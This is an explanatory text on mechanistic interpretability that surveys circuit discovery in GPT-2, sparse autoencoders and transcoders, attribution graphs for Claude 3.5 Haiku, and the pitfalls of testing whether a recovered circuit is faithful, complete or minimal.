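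Multiplication modulo 113 at first looked much messier, because networks trained on it seemed to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that earlier researchers had used the wrong set of waves. Every number from 1 to 112 is the remainder when some power of 3 is divided by 113, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, and their product, 3⁵, leaves the remainder 17. An analysis based on the exponents showed that a one-layer transformer was again adding on a circle, using only a few frequencies, with its neurons in clear groups.

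### Tracing a name through GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied a language task, where trigonometry doesn't help to identify the algorithm. They examined how GPT-2 small, a language model with about 124 million weights that OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer should be "Mary", the indirect object. They measured the model's preference as the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, built from 15 templates, the right name had the higher score 99.3% of the time. The average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name.

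To find the parts responsible, they used a form of activation patching. The basic procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a changed version, and save the activations from both runs.
2. Run it on the original again, but replace one activation with the one from the changed version.
3. Measure how far the output moves. If it moves a lot, the activation carried information that differs between the two sentences and affects the answer.

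In the changed version, Wang and colleagues replaced Mary, John and John with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar the same but left no right answer. Suppose a head normally adds 2.0 to the score for "Mary" and 0.2 to the score for "John", but adds 0.1 to each after the swap. A difference of 3.5 between the two scores then falls to 1.7, so the head was responsible for about half of it.

Swapping an activation also changes everything computed from it later, so the result doesn't show whether a head affected the output directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues therefore developed path patching, which changes only what one head sends to a chosen destination. They started at the output and asked which heads affected it directly. Then they asked which heads affected those, and so on back to the names. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups:

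| Heads | Attend from | Attend to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | first "John" | Mark "went" as the word after "John" |
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | Send the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | final "to" | second "John" | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
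| Name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | Reduce the score for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | final "to" | varies | Take over if the name movers stop working |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, John. Roughly, the circuit finds the names, rules out the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. It rules out "John" mainly by where the name appeared. When Wang and colleagues gave the duplicate-token and induction heads false information about the position of the first "John", the preference for "Mary" fell almost as far as when they disrupted the S-inhibition heads directly. Changing the repeated name but leaving it in the same place had very little effect. The circuit is using something like a pointer in programming, which stores the location of something instead of a copy of it.

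Two groups of heads were unexpected. The negative name movers work against the right answer, perhaps because hedging reduces the training loss from the model's worst mistakes. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they switched off all the name movers. The preference for "Mary" fell by only 5%, because eight other heads took over most of the name movers' function. Removing part of a network may therefore not show what that part did, since other parts can compensate.

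Wang and colleagues also used their knowledge of the circuit to mislead the model. If the circuit rules out the name that occurs twice, mentioning Mary a second time should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence about Mary's good day before the one about John's gift, the model rated "John" as more likely than "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with less than 1% without it. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

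Their account covers only attention. They could remove any one feed-forward layer except the first without much harm, but the model could no longer do the task when they removed all the later ones together. They didn't work out what those layers contribute, or why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. Although the account covered only one kind of sentence, it was, to their knowledge, the largest attempt at the time to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from beginning to end.

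### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Whole attention heads are large units that may do other jobs in other sentences. Single neurons are smaller, but superposition probably makes many of them polysemantic. A sparse autoencoder, the second network that researchers train to pick out features, takes a vector of activations x, computes a much longer list of feature values f, and tries to rebuild x from the few that aren't zero:

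f = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term of the loss is the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt vector. The second charges for every active feature in proportion to its value, and λ sets the price. (Training usually fixes the length of each column of W₂, since otherwise the network could avoid the charge with tiny feature values and huge weights.)

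Suppose an autoencoder could rebuild a vector perfectly using 50 features active at 0.2 each, or with an error of 0.5 using three features active at 1 each. If λ is 0.01, the losses are 0.1 and 0.53, so training favours the 50 features. If λ is 0.1, the losses are 1.0 and 0.8, so training favours the three. The number of features a researcher finds active on a given token therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of λ. To interpret a feature, researchers read passages of text that activate it strongly and look for what they have in common.

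An autoencoder describes a state of the network but not how the network gets from one state to the next. A transcoder has almost the same form, but it is trained to predict a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input. Researchers can then replace the layer with the transcoder and study the transcoder's features instead of the original neurons.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a version at Anthropic that they call a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of every feed-forward layer from there on. If aˡ stands for the feature values at layer l, and yˡ for the true output of the feed-forward layer, the prediction and the loss are

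ŷˡ = W^(1→l) a¹ + W^(2→l) a² + … + W^(l→l) aˡ

loss = Σ ‖ŷˡ − yˡ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c × ‖Wᵢ‖ × aᵢ)

The first sum runs over the layers and the second over all the features. Wᵢ holds the output weights of feature i, and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very strong feature adds hardly more to the penalty than a fairly strong one. This makes the penalty closer to a count of the active features.

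Letting features write to later layers makes explanations shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen, while the cross-layer version combined them into features in the first layer. This can lose information, because "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features seemed to reinforce each other from layer to layer, and the shorter explanation leaves that out.

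Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active per token.

Replacing a model's feed-forward layers with the transcoder produces a "replacement model". For the 18-layer model, the replacement's top prediction for the next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match would probably be better on ordinary text, where many words are obvious. Small errors in early layers also grow as later layers build on them. Still, the replacement isn't a translation of the model, because it disagrees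 with the original on half of the less obvious tokens.

### Attribution graphs

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model's errors. At every layer and token position, they add the difference between the true feed-forward output and the transcoder's prediction, which they call an error node. They also hold the attention weights and the numbers the model uses to rescale its activations at their values from the original run. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt, but only because of these corrections.

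With these things fixed, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has a value of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, so it contributes 2.0. A "state" feature with a value of 2 and a connection of 0.3 contributes 0.6. If error nodes add 0.4, the "Texas" feature's input is 3.0, and the feature becomes active if that exceeds its threshold. An attribution graph is a diagram of all these contributions, from the tokens of the prompt through the active features to the output.

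Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. A program removes those with little influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and still accounts for about 80% of the behaviour that the full graph explained. A person must still interpret the hundreds of remaining nodes by reading examples for each feature, labelling it, and grouping features with similar roles into "supernodes".

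Error nodes have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one stops there. They contain whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, and nobody can interpret them. Ameisen and colleagues give a severe example, in which Haiku received a request for password-stealing software written in scrambled capitals and misspellings. Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised those words.

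### From Dallas to Austin

The method worked much better on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether the model works out the state first or has memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". Separately, features for the word "capital" activate others that promote saying the name of a capital city. These and the "Texas" features activate "say Austin" features, which raise the score for "Austin". The graph also includes a shortcut that skips "Texas", so the model appears to use both routes at once.

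A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the steps on Haiku itself. They suppressed each group of features by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual value:

- Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left the "say a capital" features largely alone. The model then named the capitals of other states.
- Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and had little effect on "Texas".
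- Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and recorded the features for California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones instead, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the most convincing evidence, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin wouldn't lead to Sacramento. The model must be able to look up a capital from whichever state is represented. The circuit apparently works better for US states than for other places, since they sometimes had to activate the features for other places much more strongly.

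The method also showed that Haiku can represent possible rhymes before it starts the line they would end, which isn't visible in its output. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and activated one for "green", which changed the probabilities for the second line's last word only when they did this at the line break. They found planned words like these in about half of the poems they examined.

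### The prompts that stayed unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that the published cases are successes and that even in those they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

Attribution graphs often fail because they don't explain where a model attends. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a sentence about visiting Aunt Sally, followed by one that broke off after "Aunt". The model continued with "Sally". The graph traced this to the earlier "Sally" but didn't show why the model had gone back to that word and not another. Induction heads probably found what came after "Aunt" the first time. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because of the "B" beside the correct year, but not how it identified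 that year as correct. Wang and colleagues had explained where GPT-2's heads attend but left out the feed-forward layers. Attribution graphs have the opposite gap, so neither method would fully explain how a model processes a sentence that depends on both attention and the feed-forward layers.

The features may also be too narrow. The researchers collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Bigger transcoders reproduced the model more accurately but made this splitting worse. A person has to decide which features belong together, and the label they give the group can be wrong. Two-digit addition allows a strict check of labels, because researchers can run all 10,000 problems and see exactly when each feature is active. They found numerous errors this way in labels they had written from text examples. For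 instance, they had labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Researchers can't run such an exhaustive check on a feature that seems to represent refusing harmful requests.

A graph takes a lot of work for a single prompt. Fully annotating one can take a researcher one to two hours, according to Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. The explanations have also covered less as the models have grown:

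| Work | Model | What the explanation covers | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | about 227,000 weights | every possible input | extensive analysis by hand |
| Wang and colleagues | about 124 million weights | one type of sentence | circuit traced by hand, one group of heads at a time |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size undisclosed | one prompt per graph | one to two hours per graph |

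### Having language models write the labels

In May 2025, Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs of open-weight models. Its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says such graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations then published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can explore the graphs. The graphs were now easy to produce but slow to read, and two projects in 2026 used language models to read them.

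The first was ADAG, by Arora and colleagues, who had already traced the Dallas question through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. ADAG makes two lists for each neuron. One shows how much each earlier token contributed to the neuron's activity, and the other shows how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each likely next token. ADAG groups neurons with similar lists, and language models then write a label for each group.

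On the Dallas question, it found a group it labelled "Dallas Texas" without human help. Switching this group off reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a group labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas".

Arora and colleagues compared machine-written labels with a human expert's labels for eight groups from this circuit. Another language model read each label and predicted which tokens would matter for the group or which answers the group would promote. Each label's score was the correlation between these predictions and the true values. The machine's labels scored about the same as the human's for inputs (0.77 and 0.78) and higher for outputs (0.81 and 0.65). But the machine had a considerable advantage because it wrote 20 labels for each group and kept the one with the highest score.

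They also applied ADAG to a more practical problem. In a prompt that another team had found, an impatient user complains about "ridiculous" advice and asks what to do about five leftover pills. Llama sometimes replies that the user should take all five at once. Arora and colleagues ran the prompt 50 times for each change, and another model judged the replies. Without any change, 28% were harmful. Switching off 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the harmful share to 88%, although 21% of the replies were incoherent. Doubling the activity of 23 neurons that respond to the word "ridiculous" raised it to 90%.

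One label from the same experiment shows why such descriptions need checking. Switching off 51 neurons labelled "urgent medication reminders" eliminated the harmful replies. Arora and colleagues think these neurons help the model follow instructions in general, rather than produce bad medical advice, as the label might suggest.

Patel and colleagues tried a simpler approach on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights. They had GPT-5 mini describe each transcoder feature using five text examples and the tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses. GPT-5 mini then read the descriptions and sorted the features into supernodes. This cost about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with 585.

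Patel and colleagues tested the program on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half of which went through a US state and half through a country. It found a supernode for the middle step in 97 of them. In two of the others, the program missed relevant features that were in the graph, and in the third the graph didn't contain them. Suppressing the supernodes made the correct answers less likely and strengthening them made those answers more likely, so the supernodes did affect the output. But the researchers knew beforehand what the middle step should be. When they tried arithmetic questions, the labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier researchers had found by hand.

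Patel and colleagues also tried the program without knowing what to look for. It annotated graphs for 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, and GPT-5.4 rated how interesting each graph was. They looked at the ten best and found two of them interesting. In one, the text broke off after saying that a highway began to follow "the North", and the model predicted "Fork". Features for rivers and streams were active although the passage hadn't mentioned water, and when they let the model continue, it wrote about the Flathead River. The model may already have been representing a river when it predicted "Fork", but they haven't tested that.

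## Testing whether a recovered mechanism is the right one

To propose a circuit is to claim that certain parts of a network produce a certain behaviour. Researchers test the claim by ablating the rest of the network (switching it off or replacing its activations) and comparing the output with that of the intact network. If GPT-2 small still gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John" when only the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified are working normally, those heads are apparently enough for the task. Wang and colleagues set a stricter standard, which was that a circuit should be faithful to the model, complete, and no larger than necessary.

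### Faithfulness, completeness and size

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit's output matches the model's. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, give a common formula for it:

F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the quantity the researchers measure, such as the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". They compute it for the full model M, for the circuit C with the rest ablated, and for ∅, the network with everything ablated. F is 1 if the circuit matches the model and 0 if it does only as well as the fully ablated network. It exceeds 1 if the circuit's score gap in favor of the right answer is larger than the model's.

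The result depends on what replaces the ablated parts. The lender's two-unit network computes the log-odds of repayment as −0.6 + 0.9a − 1.6b, where a rises with years in the job and b rises with missed payments. For an applicant with ten years in the job and no missed payments, a is 3.5 and b is 0, so the log-odds are 2.55. Suppose someone claims that unit a alone is the circuit for this decision. To test the claim, they could replace b with zero, with its average over all applicants, or with its value for another applicant. Suppose the averages are 1.5 for a and 0.5 for b, and the other applicant has one year in the job and two missed payments, which makes a 0 and b 2.3.

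| Replacement | Log-odds from the circuit | Log-odds with both units ablated | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.55 | −0.60 | 1.00 |
| Average | 1.75 | −0.05 | 0.69 |
| Another applicant's value | −1.13 | −4.28 | 0.46 |

The circuit looks perfect in the first row only because b was already zero for this applicant. In the last row it gets the decision wrong, since negative log-odds mean repayment is unlikely. Neither the network nor the proposed circuit changes between rows.

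The faithfulness score of a real circuit also depends on what replaces the outputs of the heads outside it. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored the 26-head circuit with three kinds of replacement. Its faithfulness was 0.956 with average outputs, 0.644 with outputs taken from sentences with three different names, and 0.906 with constants trained to keep the circuit's output close to the full model's.

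A circuit is complete if it contains everything relevant to the behaviour, including parts that matter only when others fail. Wang and colleagues tested for this by removing the same components from the circuit and from the whole model, and checking whether both changed by about the same amount. A circuit that had GPT-2's name movers but not the backup heads could be highly faithful. However, removing the name movers would ruin its performance while barely affecting the whole model's.

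Size matters because the whole network is always a perfectly faithful and complete circuit, but it is useless as an explanation. There is no single right size, however. For the task with Mary and John, two automatic methods in Zhang and colleagues' tests kept 402 and 6,498 connections. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, therefore scores circuits over a range of sizes, so a method can't look good because of one convenient choice. It also distinguishes circuits meant to include the parts that help the model get the right answer from circuits meant to include all the parts that affect its answer. GPT-2's negative name movers, which make "Mary" less likely, belong only in the second kind.

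### The mistakes a circuit leaves out

Faithfulness is usually an average, and GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in only 884 of the 100,000 test prompts that Zhang and colleagues generated. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model 99.1% of the time without reproducing any of the model's errors.

Zhang and colleagues measured agreement separately for the prompts the model got right and those it got wrong. They tested the 26 heads and circuits from three automatic methods (ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning), replacing everything else with averages:

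| Circuit | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 heads, found by hand | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

There are only two names to choose from, so a circuit that fails to reproduce one of the model's errors gives the right answer instead. Choosing between them at random would have reproduced about half of the errors, more than any of these circuits did.

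The automatic methods searched for circuits whose probabilities matched the model's, whether the model was right or wrong. Errors were rare in the search prompts, but that doesn't fully explain the low agreement on errors. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors and fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on correct answers.

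Circuits may also reproduce fewer errors because errors tend to be close calls, which any small disturbance might reverse. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing errors with correct answers that had been equally close. On one set of science questions, a circuit for a Llama model reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of the close ones, compared with 54.9% of the errors. In that case, the circuit did poorly on close calls whether or not the answer was right. On the task with Mary and John, however, every circuit in the table still reproduced a smaller share of the errors than of the equally close correct answers. Circuits don't always do worse on errors, though. On a task of completing documentation for Python functions, the EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers.

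To find what the 26 heads were missing, Zhang and colleagues then let the search add heads at particular positions in the sentence, which resulted in 63 additions. On 26,000 new prompts, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of errors. Biasing the original circuit towards the wrong name, by enough to lose as many correct answers, reproduced 20.4%.

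Some of the additions carried information about the object in the sentence. In a prompt where one person "gave a bone to" another, the word "bone" could affect which name the model chose. Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads read from the object with what they would have read from "snack", which corrected 107 of the 137 errors that the additions had recovered. When they repeated this while holding the S-inhibition heads fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. So the object affects the answer partly by changing how strongly the model avoids the repeated name. The original account of the circuit describes names and their positions, and gives no reason to expect the object to matter.

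This is a serious gap for transparency, because people often want to look inside a system when it has made a mistake. If a bank's model wrongly refuses a loan that the proposed circuit would have approved, the circuit can't be used to explain to the applicant what went wrong. Even a circuit that reproduces the model's errors may not be the right mechanism, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, since it could give the same wrong answers for different reasons.

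### One average over several mechanisms

Most automatic methods score every connection in the network on each prompt, average the scores across prompts, and keep the connections with the highest averages. This assumes the model handles all the prompts the same way. Suppose connection A scores 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, and connection B does the reverse. Both average 0.5, so both may end up in the circuit, even though the model never uses them together.

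Rai and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by deliberately mixing two tasks. One was addition. The other, called entity binding, used prompts that listed which object was in which box and then broke off just before naming the contents of one of the boxes. They kept the top 5% of connections each time and measured faithfulness on both tasks:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
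|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two circuits are nearly useless on each other's task, so the model must do the two tasks largely by different means. Yet a single circuit recovered from the mixed prompts scores well on both. It is mostly a combination of the other two. Of its connections, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. A researcher who didn't know the prompts mixed two tasks couldn't tell from the circuit's high scores.

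A single task can contain a similar mixture. Rai and colleagues wrote different versions of four tasks, such as one with three people instead of two or one in the passive voice, and checked whether a circuit for one version worked on another. Each version's circuit worked on the other version in only 43 of 136 pairs. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

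The evidence here is weaker than in the deliberate mixture. Circuits for 86 of the pairs worked in only one direction, which could mean that one mechanism contains the other. Only seven pairs failed in both directions, and their circuits still had a typical overlap (shared connections as a fraction of all the connections in either circuit) of 0.45, compared with 0.54 for pairs that worked both ways. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts with similar connection scores before looking for a circuit in each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, since similar scores don't guarantee the same mechanism.

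### Two circuits for the same job

Averaging isn't the only way to end up with the wrong circuit. A network can also contain more than one good circuit for the same prompts. Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, which are each 0 or 1, and has to say yes when exactly one of them is 1. It has four hidden units:

p = max(0, x − y)

q = max(0, y − x)

r = max(0, x + y)

s = max(0, x + y − 1)

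output = 0.5p + 0.5q + 0.5r − s

We count the network's output as a yes if it is above 0.25. If we switch off r and s, the network still gets all four possible input pairs right, by checking whether one input is bigger than the other. If we switch off p and q instead, it also gets them all right, by adding the inputs and cancelling the total if both are 1. Each pair is an accurate circuit that needs both its units, and the two pairs have no units in common.

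A completeness test would reveal this problem. Switching off p and q destroys the first circuit but leaves the network's answers unchanged, so another part of the network must also be able to produce them. But a single unit can also fit more than one description. If the inputs are always 0 or 1, unit s could be checking whether both numbers are 1 or multiplying them, and ablations on those inputs couldn't show which description is right.

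The problem doesn't seem to be limited to contrived examples like this one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 study by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, which found that many algorithms can fit one neural network by the usual standards. The same algorithm can also fit several parts of a network equally well.

A network can have more than one correct explanation when the explanations are at different levels. For example, we can describe a pocket calculator in terms of electric currents or in terms of addition, and both descriptions are true and useful. But "compares the numbers" and "adds them up" are at the same level, and they imply different effects from damaging p.

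A more modest version of the reply is that an explanation only has to let people predict or change the network's behaviour. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to remove an unwanted behaviour from a model, but it is less reassuring to an auditor. If two circuits can each produce a loan decision and only one uses the applicant's postcode, the auditor can't determine whether the postcode mattered by picking the circuit that is easier to explain.

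### Finding the smallest circuit

If several circuits are faithful, researchers might prefer the smallest, but finding it is hard. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are 2^144 possible sets of heads, or about 2 × 10^43, which is too many to test.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether a cleverer search could always avoid this explosion. In one version of the problem, the task is to find a set of neurons, no larger than a given limit, that gives the same output as the full network on one input when all the other neurons are off. They proved that many versions are NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Limiting the number of layers doesn't remove the difficulty, and for many versions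 neither does accepting an answer that is only close to the smallest or is right only most of the time.

The proofs concern multi-layer perceptrons, networks of plain units like the lender's. A transformer's feed-forward layers are also multi-layer perceptrons, so the results are relevant to language models. However, the proofs treat each neuron as a separate part, while most circuit studies of transformers have used larger parts, such as whole attention heads. The proofs also concern the worst case, and the networks that make the search hard might be very different from those that training produces. Finding the best delivery route is also NP-hard, yet delivery companies plan good routes every day.

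Adolfi and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that researchers know too little about these problems to say what a typical case is. They also point out that existing search methods often disagree with each other or find unfaithful circuits, which suggests that the difficulty arises in practice as well as in the proofs.

The appeal to typical cases is still convincing about speed, because existing methods do find usable circuits in models like GPT-2. But it doesn't support the claim that a circuit is the smallest, since these methods can't rule out a smaller one they missed.

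Adolfi and colleagues also identify easier goals, such as finding a quasi-minimal circuit. This is a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron it is known to need, though it may also contain neurons it doesn't need. A researcher can find one by removing neurons from the network one at a time until the behaviour breaks. This has to happen at some point, because the whole network produces the behaviour and an empty one normally doesn't. With a thousand neurons, the search takes at most a thousand tests.

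### A map that can fit anything

Researchers often want to know whether a network follows a particular algorithm, as well as which parts it uses. For the task with Mary and John, Sutter and colleagues considered an algorithm with a single internal variable. The variable records whether the names follow the pattern "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to", and the algorithm uses it to choose the next name.

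To test this, researchers use activation patching. They take the activations that supposedly hold the variable from a run on one kind of sentence and copy them into a run on the other kind. If the algorithm is right, the model's answer should switch to the other name. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these patches that have the predicted effect.

The variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first train a map that rewrites the activations in new coordinates, a few of which should hold the variable. They swap those coordinates and then reverse the map. The map is usually linear, such as a rotation. Sutter and colleagues also tried small reversible neural networks, which are more flexible.

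With the most flexible of these maps, nearly all the swaps worked in a Pythia model with 410 million weights at every stage of training, even before training began, when the weights were random and the model couldn't do the task at all. With a linear map, the accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and was close to perfect only at the end.

Sutter and colleagues also proved that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm can fit any network under five assumptions:

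- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- in every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output;
- the steps of the algorithm can be matched, in order, to the layers of the network;
- the network gets the task right.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If the activations identify the input, a flexible enough map can compute everything the algorithm would compute from that input. And if some setting of the activations produces each answer, the map can supply whichever setting gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. The map then carries out the algorithm, leaving very little for the network to do. Sutter and colleagues justify both assumptions but note that they can fail in some settings. The last assumption seems less important in practice, since the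 flexible maps also worked on random networks, which can't do the task.

Most studies used linear maps, and this doesn't refute them, but it leaves researchers without a principled way to decide how flexible a map should be. A linear map could miss a variable that the network stores in a more complicated way, while a flexible one could find a variable that the network doesn't use. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

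### Readable features from random weights

A random network is a useful check on other methods too. If a method gives equally good results for a trained network and a random one, those results can't be evidence of anything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this check to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

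Researchers trained autoencoders on activations from Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, using the trained version of each model and several random versions. In some random versions, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. They then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of each feature and used the description to judge whether highlighted words in new passages activated the feature. A good score on this test means the description lets a reader predict when the feature is active.

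In many settings, especially in the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector each time a word occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation. Scores then fell almost to chance.

This is probably because a random network still preserves much of the structure of its input. If a word has the same embedding every time, it leaves a recognisable pattern in the activations even when the network's weights are random. An autoencoder can pick out that pattern, and "the word 'serendipitous'" is then an accurate description of the feature, but it doesn't reveal anything the network has learned to do.

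Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models that the scores didn't reflect. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In random models, features in every layer responded to only one or a few words. Heap and colleagues say that some of the features sparse autoencoders find in trained models clearly do come from learned computation, but a high average score for descriptions isn't enough to tell which ones.

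### Predictions on new cases

Explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree on others. In the four-unit network, "checks whether both numbers are 1" and "multiplies the numbers" agree on all the original inputs. But when x and y are both 0.5, unit s is 0 and the product xy is 0.25, so this input rules out multiplication.

The same approach exposed a weakness in the flexible maps. They worked on new sentences but failed when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names that hadn't appeared in training. A map that had captured how the model handles names in general should have worked on those too. This check is easy and effective, although the theorem doesn't establish which maps will generalise, and a bad map could still pass if the new cases are too similar to the old ones.

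Successful interventions are also good evidence if researchers have little freedom to adjust them. Lindsey and colleagues sometimes had to tune the strength of swaps like the one from Texas to California, but nobody had trained the features to produce "Sacramento". In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, training adjusted the map until the swaps had the predicted effects, so their success was much weaker evidence.

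Even when a prediction is correct, other causes may also affect the model's behavior. Wang and colleagues correctly predicted that mentioning Mary twice would mislead GPT-2, but their circuit still lacked the effect of the bone. Barez and colleagues report growing calls for interpretability research to make reproducible, falsifiable claims. The claim that "these 26 heads perform the task" is hard to disprove unless it specifies which sentences it covers and what should replace the other heads. A claim that these heads will choose the same wrong name as the model is much easier to check.

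Researchers can also test their methods on networks whose circuits they already know, such as those in InterpBench. InterpBench's creators compile a short program into the weights of a transformer, then train another transformer to do the same computation in the same places, but with weights more like those of an ordinary model. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) used an extended version of InterpBench to test how well several methods rank true connections above false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect. Two of their own methods had median scores of about 0.95 on 16 networks, although one of the two scored below 0.85 on a quarter of the networks.

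These scores show that circuit-finding methods can recover a mechanism when a definite one exists. It is less clear how far this result applies to ordinary language models, which may not contain such well-defined circuits. Tan and colleagues restrict their conclusions to the artificial networks and know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer.

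## Input scores and the model's own stated reasoning

When people who use an AI system get an explanation at all, it is usually either a set of scores for the parts of the input or text the model generates to explain its output. A bank might tell a rejected applicant, who may have a legal right to an explanation, that her missed payment counted most against her. A chatbot might list the steps behind its answer. Both kinds of explanation are easy to produce and read, but neither necessarily matches what the network computed.

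### Three effects of one missed payment

The simplest way to score an input is to change it and see how the output changes. Researchers call this feature attribution, but a "feature" here is an input, not a property the network represents internally. In the lender's two-unit network, for example, one missed payment lowered the log-odds of the applicant with five years in the job by 1.45, from 0.75 to −0.7.

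Another way is to use the gradient, which measures how fast the output responds to a tiny change in an input. Both hidden units are above zero for this applicant, so near her the whole network reduces to

log-odds = −1.53 + 0.68 × years − 2.57 × missed

By this formula, the missed payment lowered her log-odds by 2.57. That figure is too large because the formula stops holding once unit b reaches zero, which happens before the number of missed payments reaches zero.

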